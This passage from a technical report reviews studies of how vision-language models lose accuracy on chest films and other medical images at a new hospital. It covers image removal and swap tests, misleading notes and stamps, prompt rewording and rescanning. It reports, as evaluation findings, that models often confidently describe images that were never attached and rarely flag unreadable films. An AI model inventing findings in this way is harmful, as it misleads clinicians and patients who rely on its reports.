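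The version of MedGemma in the test has only 4 billion parameters, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that size may explain part of the difference. We therefore can't conclude that the medical model failed because ordinary photographs were new to it. The researchers also had no matching set of clinical images, so the test can't show whether any of the four models lost accuracy on photographs or would have found the same questions hard in any form.

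The types of error are more useful to a forecaster. A clinician classified 150 mistakes made by the three larger models and found basic geometric errors in 30% and location errors in 33%. The models regularly confused the left and right sides of the body. A hospital could tolerate this confusion if it only needed to know whether a pneumothorax was present, but not if it needed to know which lung had collapsed.

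*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger drops on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about everyday and street scenes. GPT-4o fell from 92.0% on ordinary items to 65.1% on the hardest ones, and a Gemini model of unstated version fell from 91.1% to 63.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The paper uses "out-of-distribution" in an unusual sense, for objects that fit the rest of the picture poorly or appear in an unusual form, whether or not the camera changed. Lin and colleagues used CLIP and a similar model to find these objects, and called an item hard if both models struggled to match the object to the picture. Selecting items that are hard for two models almost guarantees that other models will do worse on them.

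Many models missed objects that were present but had little to do with the main scene. Models might similarly miss a small pneumothorax on a bedside film crowded with tubes and wires. The finding comes from street scenes and kitchens, so this is only a hypothesis to test.

Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) also studied chest X-rays, but with much smaller models. In their August preprint, *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, they trained classifiers on NIH films and tested them on CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.88, and it was higher when the encoder had been pretrained on unlabelled chest films rather than ordinary photographs. The preprint gives no matching score on NIH films, so the size of any loss is unknown.

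The team also trained models to match X-rays with their reports, using Spanish films from the PadChest collection, and tested them on another collection, OpenI. The models ranked the correct report first among 6,800 candidates at most 0.06% of the time on OpenI, and at most 0.15% of the time on PadChest itself. They had barely learned the task on PadChest, so they had little accuracy to lose on OpenI. Traces of the source could still be recovered from the models' features, which agrees with the MRI and pathology results on site signatures. All the main tests used ResNet-18, a small network from 2015, so they support recurrence in small encoders but are almost no evidence about GPT or Claude.

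*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence for one part of recurrence, the unevenness across findings. It reports that models with acceptable average accuracy on chest films can perform very poorly on a single finding. The main result held on a second dataset of pneumothorax cases, each outlined by a radiologist, so doubtful labels from radiology reports are unlikely to be the cause. The models included the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL and two medical models built on it. Because the three share a foundation, their failures are not independent, and none of them is a frontier model. Still, the pattern matches the ascites result, and it appears in a general-purpose model and on one of the hospital's two findings.

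### The same image with a different question

The most direct evidence for relocation comes from changing only the question. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 100 chest films, half of them with pneumonia. MedGemma got 56% right when the options were "A) Pneumonia, B) No Pneumonia" and 75% right when the order was reversed.

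The published scores imply that MedGemma caught 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases when pneumonia was the first option listed and 25 when it was the second, with no false alarms either way. Reversing the two options therefore raised its sensitivity from 12% to 50%. Gemma, the general-purpose model that MedGemma was built from, almost always answered the multiple-choice question, but it gave no definite answer on 84 of the 100 films when asked only whether the image showed pneumonia.

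A hospital could easily introduce a change like this without noticing, such as when a software supplier rewrites the prompt. The effect may be smaller in frontier models, which are probably less fragile than models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in larger models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items from 92.0% to 78.1%, but raised the Gemini model's accuracy on the hardest items from 63.5% to 73.5%. Both models are old, and many newer ones reason before answering by default.

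RadM-Bench also tests whether the way images are presented affects scores. For the Chinese patients, the team replaced the radiologist's selected images with the whole CT or MRI scan, cut into a long series of frames. At the higher frame rate, all eight models that could take this input scored lower than they had with the selected images. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking fell from 0.79 to 0.54, a bigger drop than it had between the teaching cases and the hospital's cases. The score for o3 fell by only 0.07 with the frames, compared with 0.35 between the two sets of cases.

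Besides handling a different file format, the model had to find the few frames that mattered, and the video files had lost some detail to compression. But this is a realistic difference between two hospitals, since one may have a radiologist who picks the images while the other sends everything.

### What carries over to the forecast

The pattern of failures in the older imaging record recurs in general-purpose models. They also lose accuracy on degraded images, fail on single findings despite a good average score, and differ widely in robustness even when they score the same on clean images. A forecaster can apply these lessons from the older record with some confidence.

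The size of the losses carries over less well. The median AUROC loss of 0.055 came mostly from comparisons with a model's performance at the hospital or on the scanner that supplied its training images. A frontier model usually has no such familiar site or scanner, so it is also less likely to use a shortcut tied to the tested hospital's own markers. It could still rely on cues that are common everywhere, such as a chest drain beside a pneumothorax, or rely heavily on the text that comes with the film.

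The warning about the number of flags still applies, but the remedy is different because yes-or-no answers have no threshold to reset. MedGemma's results show that the prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model answers yes. The hospital should therefore settle on the exact prompt before it forecasts anything, and treat a new prompt as it would a new machine.

The age of the tested models limits all of this evidence. In early December 2026, the frontier models in the document tests were roughly ten to thirteen months old. In RadM-Bench, o3 was 20 months old and the GPT-4o version was two years old. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or a Claude Fable model. Newer versions may well be more robust. In Cui and colleagues' test, the gap between the best and worst of the five conditions was 2.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5.2, which was newer than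 either, had a gap of 9.4 points, so a newer model is not necessarily more robust.

A sensible forecast for effusion on the bedside films would start from the base rate and allow for a wider range of outcomes. The chance of some loss in AUROC might fall from four in five to about three in five, because the model probably has no special advantage at the original site to lose. The one-in-four chance of losing 0.10 or more should stay, because models that performed similarly on clean pages differed widely on photographs. These adjustments are judgements, since nobody has measured the same losses for a frontier model on chest films. They also assume that the new hospital exports its films properly and keeps the tested prompt. If its doctors plan to send phone photos of a monitor, the chance of a loss should return to at least four in five.

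## Testing which cues a model relies on

A frontier model might rely on the chest drain that often appears beside a pneumothorax as a cue. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of films in general, but on 50% of those where the drain is still in place after the lung has re-expanded. The hospital where the model was tested takes most of its films soon after inserting the drain, so the drain is a misleading cue in only 5% of them. The new hospital takes a film every day until the drain comes out, so the drain is a misleading cue in 30% of its films.

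error = error where the cue doesn't mislead + share of films where it misleads × extra error when it does

This gives error rates of 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 12% at the tested hospital and 10% + 0.30 × 40% = 22% at the new one. A second model that ignores drains and is wrong on 12% of films everywhere would match the first model at the tested hospital but make little more than half as many errors at the new one.

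The 40 points of extra error are the model's cue reliance. The hospital can measure it by editing films so that the cue points to the wrong answer. But any edit also disturbs the image, so in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) subtract the error under a matched control edit that is as similar as possible but doesn't mislead. Suppose that pasting "ICU" onto films without an effusion raises the error from 12% to 30%, while pasting a meaningless word of the same size raises it to 17%. Of the 18-point increase, 13 points are then due to reliance on the stamp.

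| Test | Edit | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Send the prompt alone | The score from always giving the same answer |
| Swap the image | Film of another patient with the opposite label | Film of another patient with the same label |
| Change the text | Note that suggests the wrong answer | Note of similar length that has no bearing on the finding |
| Add a marker or device tag | Stamp that goes with the wrong answer | Neutral stamp of the same size in the same place |
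| Remove a marker or device tag | Cover the marker | Cover an equal area elsewhere |

### Removing the image

The easiest test is to send the usual prompt without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford ran this test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (all released in November 2025) and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy, so a model that scored 80% with images would typically score about 60% without them.

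These figures overstate how much models can answer from the text alone, because guessing also gets some questions right. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images could keep 62.5% of that accuracy by guessing at random, which gets about half the answers right. By Asadi and colleagues' own counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% on a set of microscopy questions without images and 69% with them. The images added 37 points, which contradicts the paper's claim that in every case the models scored more without images than the images added.

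Comparing a model's accuracy with and without images is fairer after subtracting the score expected from guessing. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them. Without the pictures, it kept 57% of its total accuracy but only 38% of its accuracy above the guessing score.

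Some of the accuracy that remained without the picture came from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20% without the picture and rose to 90.9% with it. They suggest that the models had learned which options tend to accompany which answers, or had memorised some of the questions.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. The result doesn't show that frontier models ignore the images, because the text-only model had trained on more than half a million questions of the same kind.

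Refusals complicate the test further. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, took 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors and replaced each image with a blank placeholder:

| Model and release | Real image | Blank image | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
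| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental (December 2024) | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

Felizzi and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the model most dependent on the images, but they also report that its score fell so far without them largely because it refused to answer. It also refused on the 175 journal questions, where it scored 3.4% without images, far below chance. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, so GPT-4o's large drop is partly a sign of good behaviour. The differences among the other three models are too small to rank them on 60 questions.

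The hospital should therefore count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. This also tests whether the model makes up findings when an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images that they had not attached, and on average the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or declined. If an image failed to upload, a model like this could still report an effusion.

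The prompt should not mention that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Mentioning the missing image may therefore lead testers to underestimate how much the model can get from the text.

Removal has another weakness on yes-or-no questions, where it mostly reveals the model's default answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest films with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that normally use the film answered "no" to every question about a finding, apart from those they left unanswered. They kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers because "no" had been correct for those films. At a hospital where 2% of films show an effusion, a model that always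 answered "no" when asked about effusion would be right 98% of the time, with or without the film.

### Swapping the image

In a swap test, the model is given a real chest film from a different patient. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight systems with publicly available weights on yes-or-no questions about chest films. For the questions about findings that each system had answered correctly, they replaced the film with one that had either the same label for the finding or the opposite label. The answer should stay the same if the labels match and change if they are opposite.

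| System | Answers changed, same label | Answers changed, opposite label | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B (general-purpose) | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (medical) | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 119B (general-purpose) | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B (medical) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Classifier on RAD-DINO features (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

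LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed some answers after the image swaps, but about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed. Without the same-label control, its 15% rate of changed answers would have looked like weak use of the image.

Qwen3-VL and MedGemma kept about half of their answers after the correct answer had reversed. Some of these failures may come from misreading the film rather than ignoring it. The classifier on RAD-DINO features kept 40% of its answers, and its failures must come from misreading the films because it never receives the wording of the question. The difference in the last column equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement films, so it reflects both image use and skill. A difference near zero means that the answers don't follow the finding. A difference of 23 or 30 points is harder to interpret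 without an image-only system for comparison.

Gu and colleagues tested larger models by replacing the pictures in 40 questions. Each new picture matched one of the wrong options, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The team interprets this as a sign that the models had learned to pair particular pictures with particular answers. However, the models still chose the new right answer about half the time, which would be unlikely if they had ignored the picture. The team did not run a control that swapped in another picture of the original diagnosis, and it acknowledges that the new pictures may have been harder to read.

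The hospital can run both swaps on films it already has, keeping the prompt and the clinical note unchanged. It should swap portable films only for other portable films, because otherwise the view changes along with the finding, and the view may itself be a cue. When Lotfinia and colleagues restricted their comparison to films with the same view, every system stayed in the same category.

### Changing the accompanying text

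The clinical note that comes with a film can outweigh the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models whether each of 1,000 chest films was normal or showed one of five abnormalities, including pleural effusion. They then replaced either the text or the film with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The figures are accuracies:

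| Input | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Film and its own text | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Text from an opposite case | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Film from an opposite case | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Film only | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A model that used only the text would score 0.83 with the right text and 1 − 0.83 = 0.17 with the opposite text, and both models scored almost exactly that. The last row shows that they could get some information from the film, but they hardly used it when text was available.

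How alarming this is depends on what the text contained. Restrepo and colleagues describe it once as the patient's clinical history and elsewhere as a report that interprets the film. If it included a radiologist's findings, it was reasonable for a model to rely on it, and few hospitals would send such a report with a film that nobody had read yet. The results show which source these models follow when the text and the film conflict, but the effect may be much smaller for a short request such as "Rule out pneumothorax", which contains much less information.

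In another experiment, which serves as a rough control, Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented reports on unrelated examinations, such as a knee X-ray. Accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 for GPT-5 and from 0.86 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro, but from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5, an older and smaller model. So for the two frontier models, the damage came from the text's content rather than its amount.

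Older models showed the same pattern. In *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro (both 2023) on 1,014 medical cases. The models were more accurate when they received more informative text, and the team concluded that the text largely drove the models' answers about the images.

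The hospital could send the model each bedside film three times, with a different request note each time: "Rule out pneumothorax after line placement", "Follow-up, pneumothorax resolved" and "Routine film". If the answers change with the note, accuracy at the new hospital will depend on how its doctors write their requests, even if both hospitals use the same type of X-ray machine.

### Expectations about normal anatomy

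A model can also rely on what it has learned about how bodies usually look. Deleting part of the input can't remove that knowledge, but images of unusual anatomy can show when a model relies on it. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) matched 100 medical images of rare anatomy with 100 typical ones and asked simple questions, such as how many fingers a hand has. Across 25 models, average accuracy was 71% on typical images and 28% on rare ones.

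| Model and release | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 81.1% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 89.9% | 25.0% |

When the anatomy is typical, a model can answer correctly without using the image, just by assuming that it is typical. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of all 25 models on typical anatomy but below average on rare anatomy, so much of its high score may come from this assumption. About seven in eight of GPT-5's errors on rare anatomy were answers that would have been correct for a typical body.

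Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies. Mentioning in the prompt that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy on rare cases by 4 to 14 points in all but one of the models given this prompt, but it didn't close the gap. More reasoning time gave no consistent benefit. When the models could answer "unsure", they did so on only 2.5% of the rare images.

After surgeons remove a lung, fluid gradually fills the empty space and that side of the chest film turns white, which a model might report as a large effusion. A hospital with a chest surgery unit would have many more of these patients than a hospital without one. Such a hospital could collect a few dozen of these films, match them with typical films showing two lungs, and compare the model's error rates on the two sets.

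### Adding and removing markers

DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers on COVID X-rays and used random patches as the control, which is a good template for these tests. For general-purpose models, useful evidence comes from Mohammad and Younis, who tested 30 open models on ordinary photographs of objects with a handwritten sticker that named something else. One test was whether a model would report an object that was only written on the sticker.

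They first measured how much each model relied on written words by digitally pasting words onto 100 different images. Each word named an object that was absent from the image or, as the control, one that was present. This reliance was a good predictor of how many more false "yes" answers the real stickers would cause. The rank correlation was 0.93 for nine models that they had not used to develop the method and 0.76 for all 30. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.93 runs from 0.58 to 1.

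The edit has to resemble the real cue closely. Mohammad and Younis also measured reliance on pasted sentences that denied an object was there, and this reliance correlated at −0.50 with the effect of the stickers. For six models, a new text design changed the answer 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as predicted from a single earlier design. Reliance measured with yes-or-no questions didn't predict how much the stickers would mislead the models when they had to name the object in their own words.

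The hospital should therefore use stamps that appear on its own films, such as "ICU", "PORTABLE" or the name of the X-ray machine's maker. It should vary their position and lettering, and ask for answers in the format it plans to use. One hundred films per cue would give a rough estimate. With 100 images, Mohammad and Younis had a typical standard error of about three percentage points, but they used each model's probability of a wrong answer. The error would be larger with plain yes-or-no answers, although in their study these ranked the models in almost the same order.

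### Turning reliance into a forecast

These tests show what a model uses, but the hospital wants to know how well it will do elsewhere. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested eight older models on video questions and navigation tasks, and measured how many of the claims in each model's written reasoning matched what was visible. It found that models with better-supported reasoning kept more of their accuracy in unfamiliar settings, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two measures.

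Rahman and colleagues argue that accuracy on familiar material can't explain this link, but in their results it ranks the eight models in the same order as visual support does on all three benchmarks. A forecaster could therefore have ranked the models just as well without examining their reasoning. The 24 data points also come from only eight models, so they are not independent.

Shift-Reliance Alignment, which Mohammad and Younis proposed in October 2026, makes a more specific prediction:

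predicted error = source error + cue reliance × share of cases where the cue misleads

Source error is the model's error on familiar cases where no cue misleads. If there are several cues, the method adds a term for each. The method needs only an estimate of how often each cue will mislead at the new site, not the model's answers on that site's images.

Suppose model A has a source error of 0.08 and a reliance of 0.40 on the "ICU" stamp, while model B has a source error of 0.12 and a reliance of 0.10. If d is the share of films on which the stamp misleads, the predicted error is 0.08 + 0.40d for A and 0.12 + 0.10d for B. The two are equal when d = 0.04 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.13. A is better below that share and worse above it. At a share of 0.30, A's predicted error is 0.20 and B's is 0.15.

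The share depends on how often the cue is wrong, not on how often it appears. Suppose the new hospital stamps 310 of every 1,000 films, and 20 of the 1,000 show an effusion. At least 290 of the stamped films must then be free of effusion, and at most 310, so the share is about 0.30 even though nobody has labelled a single film. This works because effusions are rare there. For a common finding, the hospital would need a detector that flags misleading cases, and it would have to correct for the detector's mistakes:

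share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 26% of films, with a sensitivity of 0.82 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, the estimated true share is (0.26 − 0.02) ÷ (0.82 − 0.02) = 0.30. A weak detector makes this estimate unreliable. Mohammad and Younis's detector for one set of photographs had a sensitivity of 0.377 and a false-positive rate of 0.213, so each percentage point in the flagged share moved the estimate by about six percentage points. Its estimates for six test sets ranged from 0.59 to 1.00, although the true share was 0.80 in all of them.

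The method was tested on new photographs with questions about whether an object was present. In 80% of the questions, the scene suggested an object that was missing, such as a remote control in a living room. The predictions were fixed before any model answered. On photographs from Objects365 and OpenImages, choosing the model with the lowest source error gave an error of 30.4%, while choosing by the new score gave 18.8%.

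The improvement is large, but all eight test sets compare the same two models. Selecting by the score gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B every time and selecting by source error gave InternVL3-14B, so the result is weaker evidence than eight separate successes would be. In a wider set of 87 tests, many of them not fixed in advance, using the score changed the choice of model 29 times and lowered the error 27 times.

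The prediction failed on a third collection, COCO. Qwen2.5-VL-7B again had the best score, but its error was 6.4%, against 6.6% for the model with the lowest source error, a difference well within chance. The cue was misleading on as many questions as before, but these questions were easy. In an earlier set of COCO tests, all 21 candidate models answered about 70% of the misleading questions correctly. On the new COCO photographs, the predicted error averaged 35%, while the actual error was about 8%.

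The score is therefore better for ranking models than for forecasting their error. In the worked example, it is a reason to prefer B at the new hospital, but not to expect an error of exactly 0.15. If most of the stamped films there show obviously clear lungs, the stamp may do little harm, and A could still be the better choice.

The method doesn't always save labelling effort either. Mohammad and Younis used 650 to 1,200 labelled images to calibrate their detectors. Choosing the model that was most accurate on 100 labelled cases from the test sets came within two percentage points of their method on Objects365 and OpenImages, and did slightly better on COCO. A hospital choosing between two models could therefore run both on 100 labelled films instead. The score is more useful to a company choosing among many models for many sites. It is also more useful when pasted text may mislead a model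 without lowering its confidence, because methods that estimate accuracy from confidence then fail.

Adding up the cues is also only an approximation. In a separate test on bird photographs, the loss from several cues at once differed from the sum of the individual losses by 14 percentage points on average, and was more often smaller than larger. All 40 models in the study were open. The questions asked only whether an object was present, so the study did not test whether the score works for judging which lung has collapsed, how large an effusion is or what a written report should contain.

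The most serious gap is that the score covers only the cues somebody thought to list. The hospital can look for others by sorting the model's errors at the tested site by ward, machine, time of day and anything else on record, then testing any pattern with an edit and a matched control. Some losses in accuracy involve no misleading cue. If the new hospital's software blurs the edge of a collapsed lung, the model may miss the collapse even if it doesn't rely on stamps, drains or notes, and the score would not predict this.

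## Testing with altered, re-captured and re-scanned images

A hospital can find losses that involve no misleading cue by giving the model two versions of the same film, one as the tested hospital produced it and one as the new hospital would have produced it. The patient and the reference label stay the same, but a changed answer may still not be due to the difference between the images, because general-purpose models often change their answers even when the image is identical. The hospital should therefore first measure the noise floor, which is the share of answers that change when the model is given the same image again.

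### How often answers change on their own

Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (*Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, 2026) asked three models which tubes and catheters were visible on mostly portable chest films. They ran 50 films three times with the same prompt. The table shows the agreement between runs as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

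| Model, as tested in March 2026 | Breathing tube | Feeding tube | Central venous catheter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The paper's abstract gives a kappa range of 0.20 to 0.85, but the full results run from 0.00 to 0.92. The zeros are for a rare heart catheter that Gemini and Claude consistently reported as absent. Kappa is misleading in such cases. If one run flags a single film out of 50 and another flags none, the two runs agree on 98% of the films, yet kappa is 0. For a rare finding such as pneumothorax, the hospital should also count how many answers changed.

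Rewording the prompt can have a larger effect. On 103 films, GPT-4o found 32% of the breathing tubes with a minimal prompt and 80% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Its sensitivity for feeding tubes ranged from 24% to 85%, compared with 54% to 73% for Claude. GPT-4o's poor agreement between runs may explain part of its wider range.

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studied rewording on a larger scale, with 26,850 questions about chest films and 92,856 rewordings. Another model had checked that each rewording kept the meaning. Swapping in a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6% to 8% of answers. Rephrasing the question, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", changed 25% to 35%.

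In August, saillab (2026), the University of New Haven group behind the benchmark, published results for newer models on the 500 hardest questions from each of three collections. Rewording the questions changed 9.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and 8.4% to 9.5% of Claude Opus 5's, depending on its reasoning setting. Rewording probably changes a smaller share of answers to ordinary questions.

These figures include random changes. The data that saillab (2026) released with them include a test of repeating questions unchanged for only one model, GPT-5-mini (August 2025). On the hardest questions from an American hospital, rewording changed 11.2% of its answers, but asking the same question again changed 7.5%. So about two-thirds of the changes might have happened without any rewording, though this comparison is rough because the 11.2% counts rewordings and the 7.5% counts questions. Swapping in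 another patient's film changed 41.6% of answers, far more than repeating the question did.

A model can give consistent answers that are mostly wrong. On the hardest Vietnamese questions, where the correct answer was always "yes", GPT-5-mini answered "yes" only 4.2% of the time, yet rewording changed just 5.1% of its answers.

A model can also be consistent because it ignores the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-27B changed its answers about half as often as the smaller MedGemma-4B when they reworded questions. But it kept the same answer to 85% of questions when they replaced the film with a blank image, compared with 66% for the smaller model. They describe this as a trade-off between consistency and use of the image. A third model, CheXagent, doesn't fit that description well, because it changed its answers most often but was not the most dependent on the image. The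 hospital should still run the image-removal and swap tests before treating consistency as a good sign.

Changing the order of the images can also change a model's diagnosis. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a brain tumour had started in the brain or spread there from elsewhere. The models were given MRI scans from 90 patients as a series of slices. On one type of scan, T2-weighted MRI, reversing the slices changed 14.4% of GPT-5.4's diagnoses (March 2026 version) and 21.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's (June 2025 version). Rewording the prompt changed 8.9% and 11.1% respectively.

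The team set the models' temperature to zero, which reduces random changes but doesn't always eliminate them, so some of these changes may also be noise. Most of GPT-5.4's changes were improvements, with ten answers becoming correct and three becoming incorrect. It also switched the tumour's reported side of the brain in 20.5% of cases, although reversing the series doesn't mirror any slice.

### Three ways to change the image

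Güzel and colleagues also tested their models on 200 films from a Spanish collection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 14% of the breathing tubes there, compared with 58% in the main collection. This drop is too large to be run-to-run noise, but the patients, machines, labels and file conversion all differed between the collections. Specificity for central venous catheters rose from 9–28% to 64–70%. The team attributes the rise to the lower prevalence of these catheters in Spain, but a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect specificity. Some other difference must have contributed, and it can't be identified by comparing different films.

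Paired images avoid this problem because each film is compared with another version of itself. There are three ways to make them:

| Method | Cost | What a loss of accuracy shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter existing files with software | Low | The model is sensitive to this change at this strength | Changes that nobody thought to simulate |
| Photograph a screen or print | Moderate | The model loses accuracy with this display and camera | The X-ray machine |
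| Image the same person or slide on several devices | High | The change of device, including its settings and software, matters | Differences in patients, prevalence and labelling |

### Altering files with software

In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (2025), Cheng, Ong and colleagues added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation to 200 brain MRI scans, 200 retinal scans and 200 chest X-rays. Half the images in each set were normal, so guessing would score 50%. They tested GPT-4o, two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three open models.

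The models' average accuracy on unaltered chest X-rays was only 60%. Weak artefacts, which left the images readable, lowered it by about six percentage points, more than half of the models' margin over guessing. The effects varied widely, and noise cut the accuracy of BiomedCLIP, a medical model, from 76% to 47%.

Some alterations improved results. Random cropping raised the accuracy of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on brain tumours by 13% in relative terms, to 74%. This may be because a tumour fills more of the picture after cropping, so it keeps more detail when the model shrinks the image. A tester who counts only the answers that change from right to wrong will miss these improvements.

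Cheng and colleagues also distorted images so badly that nobody could reliably read them. On average, the models flagged only 11.5% of these X-rays as poor quality. The newer Claude version gave far fewer warnings about distorted MRI scans when it had to answer in a fixed structure. The hospital should therefore include some unreadable films in its tests and check whether the model flags them when answering in the format the hospital plans to use.

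A newer model, GPT-5-mini, did better in *Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which simulated common faults in CT, MRI and X-ray images. One fault was the streaking that appears when a CT scanner takes too few views. This streaking lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on closed questions from 79.6% to 78.2%, while two open general-purpose models, InternVL-3 and Qwen2.5-VL, lost 11 and 13 points.

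The published percentages fit a test of 280 questions, so GPT-5-mini lost a net four answers. Running the same test twice could easily produce a difference of that size. The word overlap between GPT-5-mini's written answers and the reference answers fell further, from 49% to 43%. Some of that drop may be harmless rewording, because the measure counts matching words rather than correct findings. Lingshu, a medical model, also lost only 1.4 points on the closed questions, but its training data included the dataset they came from.

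Software changes vary in how closely they match reality. Simulated motion may imitate a moving patient poorly. But hospitals already use software for windowing, compression and shrinking, so a tester can reproduce the real change in export by applying the new hospital's exact settings to the tested hospital's original files. This is the cheapest test on the list and one of the most realistic, provided the tester doesn't use copies that have already lost detail.

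### Photographing a screen or print

If doctors at the new hospital will photograph a monitor with their phones, the tester should photograph films with known labels the same way. Frontier models differed widely on photographed documents, so each model needs its own test. Printed text has much stronger contrast than the thin edge of a collapsed lung, so the document results don't show how well any model would see that edge in a photo of a monitor.

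A useful version of the test changes one condition at a time. The tester could photograph each film straight on in a dim room, then at an angle, then with a ceiling light reflected in the screen. Two photos taken under the same conditions would give a noise floor that includes small camera movements and the model's randomness. Photographing prints adds image losses from the printer and paper, so it is only worth doing if the hospital uses prints.

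### Imaging the same slide or person again

Tissue slides are ideal for paired tests because a laboratory can scan them repeatedly without harming anyone. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, did this with EAGLE, a specialised model that predicts from a lung-cancer slide whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. They scanned 224 slides from Mount Sinai on three makes of scanner and compared the model's scores for the same slide:

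| Scanners compared | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|
| Philips and Aperio | 0.828 |
| Philips and Pramana | 0.832 |
| Aperio and Pramana | 0.935 |

The AUROC was 0.870 on Philips scans, 0.877 on Aperio and 0.884 on Pramana, from slightly different numbers of slides. So the scanner made little difference to how well EAGLE ranked tumours overall, but individual scores did change. Campanella and colleagues take the correlations as evidence of robustness, but a uniform shift in the scores would leave the correlations unchanged and could still push some slides below the threshold for a positive result.

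That matters for EAGLE because its proposed workflow skips a rapid genetic test when the score is extreme, which under the most cautious setting means below 0.004 or above 0.999. A laboratory that changes its scanner should count how many slides cross those thresholds. At two European hospitals, the AUROC was lower, at 0.772 on 95 slides and 0.808 on 76. These samples are small, but they suggest that other differences between hospitals can matter more than the make of scanner.

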